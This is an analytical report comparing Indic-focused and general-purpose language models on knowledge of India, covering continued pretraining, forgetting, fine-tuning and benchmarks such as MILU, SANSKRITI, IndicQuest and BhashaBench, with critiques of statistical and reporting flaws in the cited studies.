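The most likely explanation for the 2024 results is therefore a combination of limited Indian text, light training methods and an old base model. None of the comparisons fully separates these causes.

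### Adapting a newer model with a trillion tokens

By 2026, developers could adapt models on a much larger scale. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI adapted an NVIDIA mixture-of-experts model with 31.75 billion parameters. The company added 32,000 tokens for eight Indian languages to the model's vocabulary, then continued pretraining it on about 1.27 trillion tokens. The table compares the original model with the version trained on about 1.17 trillion of those tokens, which the company chose for later tuning.

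| Test | Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | Indian examinations | 40.63 | 53.52 | +12.89 |
| ARC-Challenge-Indic | School science in Indian languages | 35.23 | 48.20 | +12.97 |
| SANSKRITI | Indian culture | 84.15 | 80.82 | −3.33 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects, in English | 78.50 | 75.11 | −3.39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic questions, in English | 64.83 | 55.43 | −9.40 |

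The simplest explanation for these results is that the model became much better at understanding Indian languages but no better at recalling facts about India. It gained as much on school science in Indian languages, which has little to do with India, as it did on MILU, and its score on Indian culture fell. The original model already scored 84% on SANSKRITI, so language was evidently not much of an obstacle there.

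A smaller trial run fits this reading. Benki and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 120 billion tokens, 45% of them Indic, and reported its MILU scores by language. The Kannada score rose from 32.8 to 47.2 and the Tamil score from 34.2 to 46.6. Hindi, the strongest of the eight Indian languages at the start, fell from 53.1 to 51.4, and English fell from 65.6 to 63.9. The gap between the best and worst Indian language shrank from 20 points to less than 6. If the new text had mainly supplied facts about India, the Hindi and English scores should have risen too, since MILU's questions in those languages are also about India.

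This is the reverse of the Basque result, where scores on local questions rose by up to 13 points in English. Llama 2's training data probably contained little about the Basque Country, whereas a 2025 model has been trained on a great deal of English text about India, so further training may add few of the facts that SANSKRITI tests. The model's recall of facts too obscure for SANSKRITI could still have improved without affecting any of these scores. The team also ran the experiment only once and trained no comparison model with the original tokenizer.

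NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also continued Nemotron Nano's pretraining with different Indic shares, for 200 billion tokens each time.

| Indic share | Indic tokens | MILU |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 46.8 |
| 10% | 20 billion | 58.8 |
| 20% | 40 billion | 60.2 |
| 30% | 60 billion | 61.1 |

The model gained 12 points over the first 20 billion Indic tokens but only 2.3 over the next 40 billion. A rapid early gain would fit a model that mostly needed practice in the languages before it could use what it already knew. Learning rare local facts should produce a more gradual gain. However, the comparison does not include a run that continued training without Indic text, so some of the early gain may have come from the extra training itself.

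### Tuning without new pretraining

Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M from a Mistral model using only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AIKosh's *sarvamM* (2025), the model's entry in an Indian government repository, lists average improvements of 20% on Indian-language tests, 21.6% on mathematics and 17.6% on programming. The largest gain, 86%, was on school arithmetic in Indian languages written in Latin letters. Sarvam AI reports a loss of about one percentage point on MMLU in English.

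Most of Sarvam-M's published scores come from a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can raise a mathematics score without any new knowledge. None of the listed improvements is specific to facts about India, and tuning that focused on reasoning and responses was unlikely to add many such facts. Krutrim-2 cannot be compared with its starting model even to this extent, because Krutrim has not disclosed the weights it started with.

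In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tried to put more local content into the tuning examples. They created 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. Some are translated English reasoning problems. The rest are questions and answers that a large open model wrote based on Wikipedia pages in each language, including pages about regional festivals, food and architecture.

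The team tuned Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on the two parts separately and together. Its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 56.2 to 56.8 with the translated reasoning problems alone, and to 59.2 with either the Wikipedia-based examples alone or both parts. Most of the tests were Indian-language versions of general English ones, so the averages don't show how much the model learned about India.

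Chitale and colleagues gathered practical questions from Indian communities and used them to compare seven tuned versions of Phi-4. GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better in 91,982 comparisons, about 4,400 for each pair of models. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The version tuned on UPDESH came first with 1,696, followed by one tuned on IndicAlign, an older Indian collection, with 1,659. That gap means the UPDESH version would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. Versions tuned on two broader multilingual collections scored much lower, at 1,311 and 1,208.

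These preferences do not measure factual accuracy, because GPT-4o judged cultural relevance and helpfulness without reference answers. A confident, well-organised answer with the wrong subsidy rate could beat a clumsy but correct one, particularly if GPT-4o did not know the rate. When people and GPT-4o rated samples of the training data, they agreed on 96–98% of ratings for toxicity but only 45–60% for qualities such as fluency.

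The seven models also did not include the original Phi-4. The ratings therefore show which collection produced the answers GPT-4o preferred, but not whether tuning on any of the collections made the model better than the original Phi-4.

### Why models forget

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters help a language model answer questions on subjects as different as Basque sport and James Bond, and each training step adjusts them to predict the new text better. If that text contains no global facts, nothing in the training process corrects an adjustment that happens to damage the model's recall of them.

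Llama 2 7B lost 11 points on global questions, while the larger versions lost 3 or 4. This may be because a small model has less room to store new facts without disturbing old ones. But the 13B model lost slightly less than the 70B model, so size is not the only influence.

Gnani.AI's early attempts show that a small change to a model can do a lot of damage. The team intended to train only the numbers for its new tokens and freeze everything else, but a quirk in the training software let the numbers for the old tokens drift by about 4%. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that the model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of everyday common sense, dropped from 79% to 34%. The training loss, which developers normally watch, had looked fine throughout.

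The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing text like the original training data into the new text. After Gnani.AI fixed the fault, a run on Indian text alone brought the HellaSwag score back only to 50%. A later run with 10% English text restored it to 79%. The team changed other things between these runs, so the English text may not account for the whole improvement.

Replay did not prevent losses in the main training. More than half of the first 974 billion tokens were English, but the MMLU score fell by over 3 points and the MMLU-Pro score by 10. A second stage with under 12% Indic text left the MMLU score unchanged and recovered less than a point on MMLU-Pro. Raj and colleagues think the kind of English matters. In that second stage, 61.5% of the tokens were reasoning, mathematics and code, and only 17.5% came from material meant to preserve knowledge. A model can keep training on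 English text of this kind and still lose knowledge of history or law.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat could replay the original training mixture because they were training NVIDIA's own model. Outside developers usually have to approximate the mixture, since few companies publish all of it. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared different shares of Indian text, six of twelve English scores were below the starting level at every share, but none fell by more than 2.6 points. Some programming scores rose. No score fell steadily as the share of Indian text increased. The English tests covered mathematics, programming and common sense more than factual knowledge, so they would have missed some of the damage that showed up on MMLU in Gnani.AI's model.

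Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also helps preserve a model's English. Benki and colleagues tried four rates. The highest gave the best predictions on a sample of mostly Indian text, but a rate ten times lower preserved English best. Testing only on the Indian sample would therefore have favored a rate that did more damage to the model's English. LoRA limits the changes by leaving the original parameters alone, but that may also limit how much new material a model learns.

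### When a lower score is not forgetting

A model's score can also fall while its ability survives. After continued pretraining and instruction tuning, Gnani.AI trained its model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, tool use, structured output and multiple-choice questions. Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, compared the model's performance before and after this stage. Its score fell by 19.3 points on a test of answering questions about a supplied passage in an Indian language, but rose by 11.7 points on the English version.

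The main cause was the language of the answers. The model answered 8.7% of the Indian-language questions in English before reinforcement learning and 91.7% afterwards. The scoring software compared the English answers with references in Indian languages and marked most of them wrong. None of the rewards depended on answering in the user's language. In a sample of early training attempts, answers in Latin script earned slightly higher rewards on average, mostly on tasks where a number or the name of a software function was enough.

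This test measures reading rather than closed-book recall, but a recall test that expects answers in Hindi could have the same problem. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs to record both the language the model answers in and how often its answers match the expected ones.

The team also trained a separate version with Indian-language tasks and a reward for using the right language. It scored 19 points higher than the released model on exact answers to the Indian-language passage questions, but 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 13 points lower on a programming test. Several parts of the training had changed at once, so the researchers could not tell which caused the losses.

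## Indian-built and general models on the same questions about India

Before-and-after experiments show what extra Indian text does to one model, but someone choosing a model has to compare finished ones, and published scores are not much help. Agarwal and Jain list the tests each Indian developer reports, and the lists barely overlap. Sarvam AI reports a score on MILU's examination questions for its 30B model but not for its 105B model. BharatGen tested its earlier PARAM-1 on both MILU and SANSKRITI, then dropped MILU when it tested Param2.

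Two 2026 studies each compared Indian-built and general-purpose models on the same questions about India, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain and colleagues used 3,471 questions per model and found that Google's Gemma 4 31B outperformed the Indian-built Sarvam-30B on knowledge of India. *Inspect India Evals*, a set of tests from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gives the Indian-built Sarvam-M 60% on Indian cultural knowledge and four general-purpose models between 10% and 30%, but these scores are based on only five questions per model.

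### How Jain and colleagues built their questions

Jain and colleagues used school textbooks, guides to the national civil service examinations, and some reference works on law and on the history of Indian science and sport. They also used textbooks from the Maharashtra state board and guides to that state's civil service examination, so Maharashtra is better covered than other states.

After software had converted the books to text and cut them into passages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from each passage. Its instructions required each question to be about India, make sense without the passage, and have a single correct answer of one to five words, copied exactly from the passage.

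Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the first round of checking, using separate instructions. It scored each question-answer pair from 0 to 10 on nine qualities, including correctness, difficulty and relevance to India, and flagged wrong answers for removal. Because several books cover the same ground, the team then used software to group questions with similar meanings and kept the highest-scoring one in each group. The grouping was fairly coarse. One group had four questions with the answer "Brahmi script", although they asked about different inscriptions, including some in Sri Lanka, and the team kept only a question about South India.

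Three annotators then read every pair that had passed the automated checks and removed 20–25% of them for factual errors, ambiguity, obvious answers or too weak a connection with India.

The figure of 3,471 is probably the number of pairs left after this review, though the paper does not make this clear. The paper says that the team translated the verified pairs, and the published total of 69,420 pairs in 20 languages is exactly 20 times 3,471. In that case, the annotators started with roughly 4,300 to 4,600 pairs. However, the paper gives the number before it describes the review, which suggests that 3,471 is the count before review. If so, the scores below include some 700 to 870 questions that the annotators rejected.

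OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini translated the English question-answer pairs into 19 Indian languages. The team had first tried Google's translation tools, which translated legal and political terms inconsistently. The researchers sent questions and answers in separate batches so that GPT-5.4 Mini could not match them. This kept it from changing an answer to the one it would have given, but the model also had to translate answers such as "Toranas", the carved gateways of a Buddhist monument, without context.

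### Results in English

Jain and colleagues marked the answers in two ways. The main method used an LLM judge, Gemma 3 12B, another Google model, to check whether, given the question, the tested model's answer meant the same as the reference answer. This method can match different names for the same king, such as "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle".

The other way was string matching, in which a program checks whether the model's answer contains the reference answer letter for letter, ignoring capitalization. If the reference is "Waghnakh", a clawed weapon, the program marks "Vagh Nakh" wrong. A variant that required only that every word of the reference appear in the answer, in any order, never changed a model's overall score by more than half a point.

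The table shows the percentage of the 3,471 English questions that each model got right.

| Model | Developer | LLM judge | Exact string match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 62.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 60.1 | 37.8 |
| Sarvam-30B | Sarvam AI | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 41.1 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 35.4 | 18.2 |

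Gemma 4 31B got 2,158 questions right and Sarvam-30B got 1,692, a gap of 13.4 percentage points. The paper gives 13.5 because it uses the rounded scores. Sarvam-30B beat the two small models from 2024 by about 8 and 13 points.

Another 3,471 questions from the same kinds of books would have produced slightly different scores. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* questions, is:

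margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

With scores of 0.622 and 0.487 on 3,471 questions, the margin is 0.023, or 2.3 points, so the gap between Gemma 4 and Sarvam-30B on questions of this kind is probably between 11 and 16 points. The formula assumes that the two models' results are unrelated, but they answered the same questions and probably both did poorly on the hardest ones, so the true margin is likely to be smaller. Gemma 4's lead of 2.1 points over GPT-5.4 Mini is within the margin, and GPT-5.4 Mini scores slightly higher under exact string matching.

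The next table shows the English results for Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-30B by subject. The first two score columns come from the LLM judge, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Subject | Questions | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam-30B | Gap (judge) | Gap (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 233 | 70.0 | 48.5 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| Culture | 534 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| Law | 494 | 50.8 | 31.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
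| History | 510 | 65.1 | 48.6 | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Geography | 499 | 59.3 | 45.9 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Commercial studies | 153 | 75.2 | 67.3 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Political science | 450 | 72.7 | 67.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Sports | 273 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Science | 325 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Sarvam-30B trailed most in art and culture, where it should have done relatively well if it had learned many local facts that general-purpose models miss. Each subject has only a few hundred questions, so the gaps in the judge's scores in the last four rows are all small enough to be due to chance. In science, the two models tie on exact matches, and Sarvam-30B leads by one question on the looser word-matching test.

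### What string matching settles

Google developed both Gemma 4 and the judge, so the judge might favour answers phrased the way a Google model would phrase them. Under exact string matching, which uses no judge, Gemma 4 still leads Sarvam-30B by 334 questions, or 9.6 points. This gap is smaller in points than the one under the judge, but every model's score also fell. Sarvam-30B had 22% fewer correct answers than Gemma 4 under the judge and 26% fewer under string matching. If the judge had been biased against Sarvam-30B, the relative gap should have shrunk under string matching.

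The results for GPT-5.4 Mini give a rough idea of how large any favouritism could be. Gemma 4 gains 2.5 points on GPT-5.4 Mini when the judge replaces string matching, and part of that gain may come from spelling. Even if it were all favouritism, and Sarvam-30B were equally affected, it would account for less than a fifth of the 13.4-point gap.

String matching can unfairly penalize a model that spells an Indian word differently from the textbook, because such words often have several accepted spellings in English. Switching to string matching lowered scores by 17 to 25 points, with the smallest drops in law and sports, where many answers are dates or fixed English names such as "Durand Cup". The judge should accept most alternative spellings, though, and Gemma 4 leads under both methods.

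The scores themselves are less certain than the ranking. Nobody has compared a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, so some answers that the judge accepted and string matching rejected could be wrong.

### What it leaves open

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions and checked them, and it could discard any question-answer pair that conflicted with what it had learned in training. The remaining questions may therefore be ones that Gemini is more likely to answer correctly, and changing how answers are marked cannot correct such a bias. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's score of 86.9% cannot be fairly compared with the other models' scores. Gemma 4 may have trained on some of the same text as Gemini, so it could have benefited too.

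GPT-5.4 Mini is again the best evidence against a large benefit to Google models. It also beat Sarvam-30B, by 11.4 points with the judge and 10 with exact matching. A bias towards Google models cannot explain that result, because OpenAI's training data is separate from Google's. Any such bias also did little for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which finished below Sarvam-30B.

Refusals to guess may also have skewed the comparison. The prompt told each model to leave the answer empty if it did not know, and an empty answer counted as an error, so a model that guesses well could outscore a more cautious one. String matching also marks empty answers wrong. Jain and colleagues do not report how many answers each model left empty. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) notes that on another closed-book test, both models seldom decline to answer and attempt far more questions than comparable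 models. If Sarvam-30B behaved the same way here, empty answers lowered its score only slightly.

The test format might have lowered its score more. The prompt supplied the questions as structured data and required a reply in the same form, with no other text. A model that broke the format could lose points even when its answers were correct. Both models can also run with or without writing out their reasoning first. The paper does not report formatting failures or which mode the team used.

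The source books are the main reason for caution in generalising from these results. Apart from the Maharashtra material, they are mainly national textbooks and guides, whose facts are often easy to find in English. Questions drawn from Kannada newspapers or Odia schoolbooks might narrow the gap or reverse it. Jain and colleagues plan a version in which a fifth of the questions for each language come from that language's region, which would better test state-level knowledge.

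### Size, architecture and training data

Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-30B are similar in total size, but Gemma applies about 13 times as many parameters to each token. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes a dense model, which uses all of its 30.7 billion parameters for each token, while Sarvam-30B uses only 2.4 billion.

How much this matters depends on whether recall depends on total or active parameters. Li tested 93 models and found that scores rose about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, the expected gap is only 1.5 points if Sarvam-30B can store as much as a dense model with 25 billion parameters, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply. If only active parameters counted, the expected gap would be almost 18 points, more than Jain and colleagues measured. Total parameters predicted scores better than active ones in Li's sample, so the smaller estimate is probably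 closer. Both estimates are rough because Li used different questions.

Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B is a fairer comparison because it is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 25.2 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. Jain and colleagues did not test it, but Artificial Analysis did, using a general knowledge test. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics, with scores from −100 to 100. Wrong answers lower the score, but declining to answer does not.

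| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | −45 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | −48 |
| Sarvam-105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | −60 |
| Sarvam-30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | −72 |

The Gemma scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026). The two Gemma models scored 3 points apart despite their different designs, while Sarvam-30B scored 24 points below the mixture-of-experts Gemma. Sarvam-105B also scored lower than both Gemma models, although it has more than three times as many total parameters as either. This suggests that architecture explains only a small part of the gap in Jain and colleagues' test.

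This evidence is indirect, though, because the questions are not about India and the score reflects both knowledge and how often a model declines to answer. Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, scored −20, better than any of the four in the table. It is unlikely to contain more factual knowledge than they do, so it probably declined more often.

Sarvam-105B would have been a useful addition to IndicQuest because it can store more facts. *VakyArth* (2026) compared it with Gemma 4 31B on understanding implied meaning and context in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Gemma 4 got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right and Sarvam-105B got 77%. These questions test the use of language rather than facts, so the result doesn't measure local knowledge. It does make it less likely that the larger Sarvam model has a general advantage in Indian languages that the smaller one lacks.

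The training data also differ, and outsiders cannot compare them properly. Sarvam-30B was trained on 16 trillion tokens. Google says that Gemma 4's data include text in over 140 languages and end in January 2025, but its description of the model gives no token count. Gemma 4 could have trained on more text about India than Sarvam-30B did, even if such text made up a smaller share of its data.

Jain and colleagues reasonably conclude that training on Indian languages does not guarantee an advantage, and that the gap can't be attributed to pretraining alone because the two models differ in other ways. Gemma 4 is the better choice for questions like these, but Sarvam-30B's Indian text may still have helped it. To find out, Sarvam AI would have to train the same model without that text, and it might well score below 48.7%.

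### Checking the scores in Indian languages

Jain and colleagues also compared Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-30B in nine Indian languages, using only the LLM judge. Some of the printed scores cannot be correct. The paper reports an art score of 69.3% for Gemma 4 in Assamese, but 161 right answers out of 233 would give 69.1%, and 162 would give 69.5%. Gemma 4's art scores in Telugu, Odia, Sanskrit, Bengali and Tamil also match no whole number of right answers, and neither do several of Sarvam-30B's scores in Odia and Sanskrit.

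The doubtful columns are also strangely regular. Gemma 4 scores 0.1 or 0.2 points higher in Telugu than in Odia in all nine subjects. Real gaps between languages vary much more by subject. The gap between Gemma 4's Hindi and Marathi scores, for example, is zero in art and 14.9 points in law.

The overall gap between the two models is 23.7 to 23.9 points in each of the six doubtful languages. In the other three Indian languages it is 17.4, 25.7 and 28.3 points, an average of 23.8. Estimating the results for the six languages from the other three could produce this pattern, but the paper does not mention any estimates or explain the pattern.

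The English, Gujarati, Hindi and Marathi scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers for both models, so only these are safe to use.

| Language | Gemma 4 31B | Sarvam-30B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.2 | 48.7 | 13.5 |
| Gujarati | 58.1 | 40.7 | 17.4 |
| Marathi | 60.7 | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 38.6 | 28.3 |

Gemma 4's lead over the Indian-built model is larger in all three Indian languages than in English, even though the Indian-built model was made for those languages. Gemma 4 leads in every subject in each of the three. The gap doubles from English to Hindi, and with 3,471 questions per language, chance cannot explain that difference.

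The marking rules might explain some of it. The judge had instructions to reject any answer that wasn't in the language of the question. If Sarvam-30B answered some Hindi questions in English, it lost those marks even when it had the right fact. Gnani.AI's model did this on a large scale after reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues instructed every model to use the language of the question, but they do not report how often each one did so. They used string matching only on the English answers, so it can't be used to check the Hindi marks.

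Sarvam-30B answered 353 fewer questions correctly in Hindi than in English, although the facts were the same. It evidently had many of these facts but failed to produce them in an acceptable form when asked in Hindi. Counting the answers given in the wrong language would show how many of these failures were due to the language of the reply.

In an apparently contradictory result, Sarvam AI reports that Sarvam-30B gave the better answer in Indian languages 89% of the time in the company's own comparisons. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and asked Gemini 3 to choose between pairs of answers based on fluency, script, usefulness and length. Sixty of the prompts were about science, mathematics or programming, and the other 50 were general chat. A model can do very well on such a test by writing good Hindi, even if it knows hardly anything about India.

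### Five questions on Indian culture

*Inspect India Evals* covers several subjects, including bias and safety, but only two of its six modules test knowledge. One of these, Indian Cultural Knowledge, has 300 open-ended questions. For each question, a rubric lists four criteria that a full answer should meet, and an LLM judge scores the answer from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Cultural knowledge |
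|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10% |

The paper concludes from this that ordinary global pretraining is not enough for a model to learn Indian culture and that targeted Indian training is necessary. It also credits Sarvam-M with a better understanding of regional traditions and festivals, but the module has no section on either. Its five subjects are the constitution, history, health policy, agriculture and state government.

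A bigger problem is that the researchers tested each model on only five of the 300 questions. To compare the best and worst models, they counted a rubric score of at least 0.5 as a success, which gave Sarvam-M three successes out of five and DeepSeek-R1 none.

The simple margin formula works badly with so few questions. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate *p* from *n* questions:

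( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), three successes out of five give a range from about 23% to 88%, and none out of five gives 0% to 43%. The ranges overlap, so Sarvam-M and DeepSeek-R1 could be equally good at questions of this kind. On IndicQuest, by comparison, the gap between Gemma 4 and Sarvam-30B in English is almost six times its margin of error.

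The researchers ran a significance test that gave a p-value of 0.222. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually want one below 0.05. The printed figure looks like a mistake, since comparing three out of five with none out of five gives 0.167 on the test they used, but neither value is significant. They also picked the best and worst of five models after seeing the scores, which makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance. The paper calls the results preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per test. Running all 300 questions would have cut the margin of error on a score of 60% to about 5.5 points.

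Other parts of the setup add to the uncertainty. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models under test, so it graded its own answers. It was also the weakest of the six models in Jain and colleagues' comparison, although the rubric would have supplied some of the facts it lacked. All five models were compressed to about four bits per parameter, which saves memory but can lower accuracy.

Even a reliable 60% would not support the paper's case for "targeted Indic pretraining", because Sarvam-M had none. Sarvam AI only tuned a finished Mistral model. A real advantage over Mistral's own version would show that tuning can help, but the researchers did not test that version.

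The module on academic knowledge is a little larger, with five questions in each of 16 languages. Sarvam-M scored 46.2% and Gemma 2 27B scored 32.5%, but that difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 15 points. DeepSeek-R1, which has no particular focus on India, scored highest, at 80.6%. Its scores in individual languages include 66.7% and 50%, which are impossible with five marked answers, so the researchers probably marked fewer for this model. The questions come from MMLU, and most have nothing to do with India.

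Sarvam-M's 40% in English on this module is also hard to reconcile with the 87% that Sarvam AI reports on the full MMLU. With only five questions, chance could easily distort the score, but a gap this large makes it likely that the model's compression or the program that extracted its answers also lowered it.

### A larger comparison from Sarvam-M's developer

Sarvam AI's own scores for Sarvam-M are more informative because they include the original Mistral model and come from much larger tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MILU, MMLU and the trivia set TriviaQA.

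| Test | Sarvam-M | Mistral Small | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU, in English | 83 | 78 | 77 | 75 |
| MILU, in Indian languages | 75 | 59 | 65 | 60 |
| MMLU, in English | 87 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| TriviaQA, in Indian languages | 83 | 78 | 85 | 83 |

In English, Sarvam-M scored 5 points higher than Mistral Small on Indian examinations (MILU) and 1 point lower on general academic questions. The Basque experiment showed a stronger version of this pattern, with local scores rising and global ones falling. Sarvam-M may have learned some facts about India during tuning, or writing out its reasoning may only have helped it with MILU's arithmetic. On TriviaQA, which depends more directly on recall, Sarvam-M scored slightly below Gemma 3 and level with Llama 3.3. TriviaQA's questions are mostly global, however, so this result does not show which model is more accurate about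 India.

The models' release dates partly explain why the studies differ. Sarvam-M came out in May 2025, and the four general-purpose models it beat on five questions date from 2024 or January 2025. Sarvam-30B also beat general-purpose models from 2024 on IndicQuest, though Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B have far fewer total parameters. It lost to Gemma 4 31B, which Google released about a month after Sarvam-30B came out.

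## Results by subject: culture, law, farming, medicine and university exams

An Indic-focused model can score lower on average and still be the better choice for one subject. When Jain and colleagues compared Sarvam-30B with Gemma 4 31B in English, Sarvam-30B trailed by the most in art and culture and nearly tied in science, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. Several other tests that report results by subject mostly cover older and smaller Indian models. Nearly all of them use four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

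### Indian culture

Forty annotators wrote the questions in *SANSKRITI*, using Wikipedia, the *Times of India*, Google's arts and culture site and two Indian websites about customs and travel. General-awareness questions ask for a fact, and association questions ask what an item is connected with. The rest describe something and ask which Indian state or which country it belongs to. All the questions are in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

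| Model | All questions | General awareness | Association | State | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHathi 7B | 32 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 43 |
| Navarasa-2.0 7B | 40 | 56 | 26 | 28 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 81 | 58 | 61 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 93 | 85 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 96 | 82 | 80 | 93 |

Mistral-7B is a general-purpose model the same size as the two Indic-focused models. It beat Navarasa-2.0, which was adapted from Google's Gemma 7B, by 30 points and OpenHathi by 38.

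Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenHathi got 20% of the state questions right, but random guessing on about 5,000 questions would almost never score below 23%. A model that does worse than chance has usually mishandled the prompt. In *BHRAM-IL*, Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with Navarasa-2.0, which often gave empty or malformed answers until they rewrote their prompts for it.

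The fairest comparison would be between each Indic-focused model and the model it was built from, but the test included neither of those original models. Mistral-7B looks like the better choice for these questions, but the results don't show that the Indian training did any harm.

The country questions are a weak test of local knowledge. In the published examples about Bihar, the right answer is always India, so a model could do well by choosing India whenever it is an option. The state questions are harder, and even GPT-4o missed a fifth of them.

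The models scored relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra and poorly on Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura. They tended to do better on states with internationally known cities, as one would expect if recall depends on how much people write about a place. They did well on religion and traditional medicine and poorly on costume, cuisine and art.

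### A small model trained on Hindi and English

BharatGen's PARAM-1 offers a more even comparison, because Pundalik and colleagues tested it against other untuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They describe its corpus as 25% Hindi, but their token counts imply 37%, with Hindi making up 1.52 trillion of the first 5 trillion tokens and half of the remaining 2.5 trillion. After the first phase of training, the model sometimes failed to recall facts, so the team added more encyclopaedias, textbooks and similar material to the second phase.

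The table compares three tests about India with two general ones, MMLU and TriviaQA. All scores are percentages.

| Model | SANSKRITI | MILU, English | MILU, Hindi | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM-1 2.9B | 60.2 | 36.3 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 38.5 |
| Sarvam-1 2B | 52.6 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 48.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.7 | 49.8 | 33.6 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8 | 44.7 | 29.2 | 47.1 | 32.9 |
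| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | 37.6 | 29.4 | 53.9 | 50.8 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 61.0 | 36.1 | 26.1 | 41.0 | 27.5 |

PARAM-1 came fourth of six on Indian culture and second on Indian examinations in Hindi, where every model scored close to chance. Pundalik and colleagues call its results on India-specific tasks state of the art, but their table doesn't support that. They also report its MILU score in Hindi as 48.3% in the text but 30.2% in the table. In the table, PARAM-1's common-sense scores in Hindi are identical to those in English, which looks like a copying error.

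A model with relatively strong local knowledge should do better on SANSKRITI than its score on global trivia would suggest. PARAM-1 fits this pattern when compared with Llama 3.2, scoring 12 points lower on TriviaQA but 5 points higher on SANSKRITI. Compared with Gemma 2, however, it scores 6 points higher on TriviaQA and 10 points lower on SANSKRITI. PARAM-1's apparent local advantage therefore depends on which general-purpose model it is compared with.

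BharatGen has published less about Param2 than about its smaller predecessor, PARAM-1. Agarwal and Jain describe the public evidence on Param2 as limited but found broad results for Sarvam AI's models.

### Law, farming, finance and Ayurveda

Indic-focused models are more likely to show an advantage on professional knowledge, because much of it differs from one country to another. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 74,166 questions from more than 40 Indian examinations, including state civil service papers. The questions cover agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. About 71% are in English and the rest are in Hindi.

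The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers, with the English score first and the Hindi score second.

| Model | Ayurveda | Agriculture | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM-1 2.9B | 41.1 / 38.0 | 33.1 / 28.0 | 36.2 / 32.9 | 32.2 / 29.6 |
| Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi 4B | 34.8 / 32.8 | 36.7 / 36.5 | 40.8 / 37.6 | 35.0 / 31.4 |
| Sarvam-1 2B | 29.7 / 28.4 | 30.8 / 27.6 | 30.9 / 26.7 | 29.7 / 27.3 |
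| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.6 / 31.9 | 44.6 / 32.7 | 45.0 / 34.0 | 39.5 / 32.1 |
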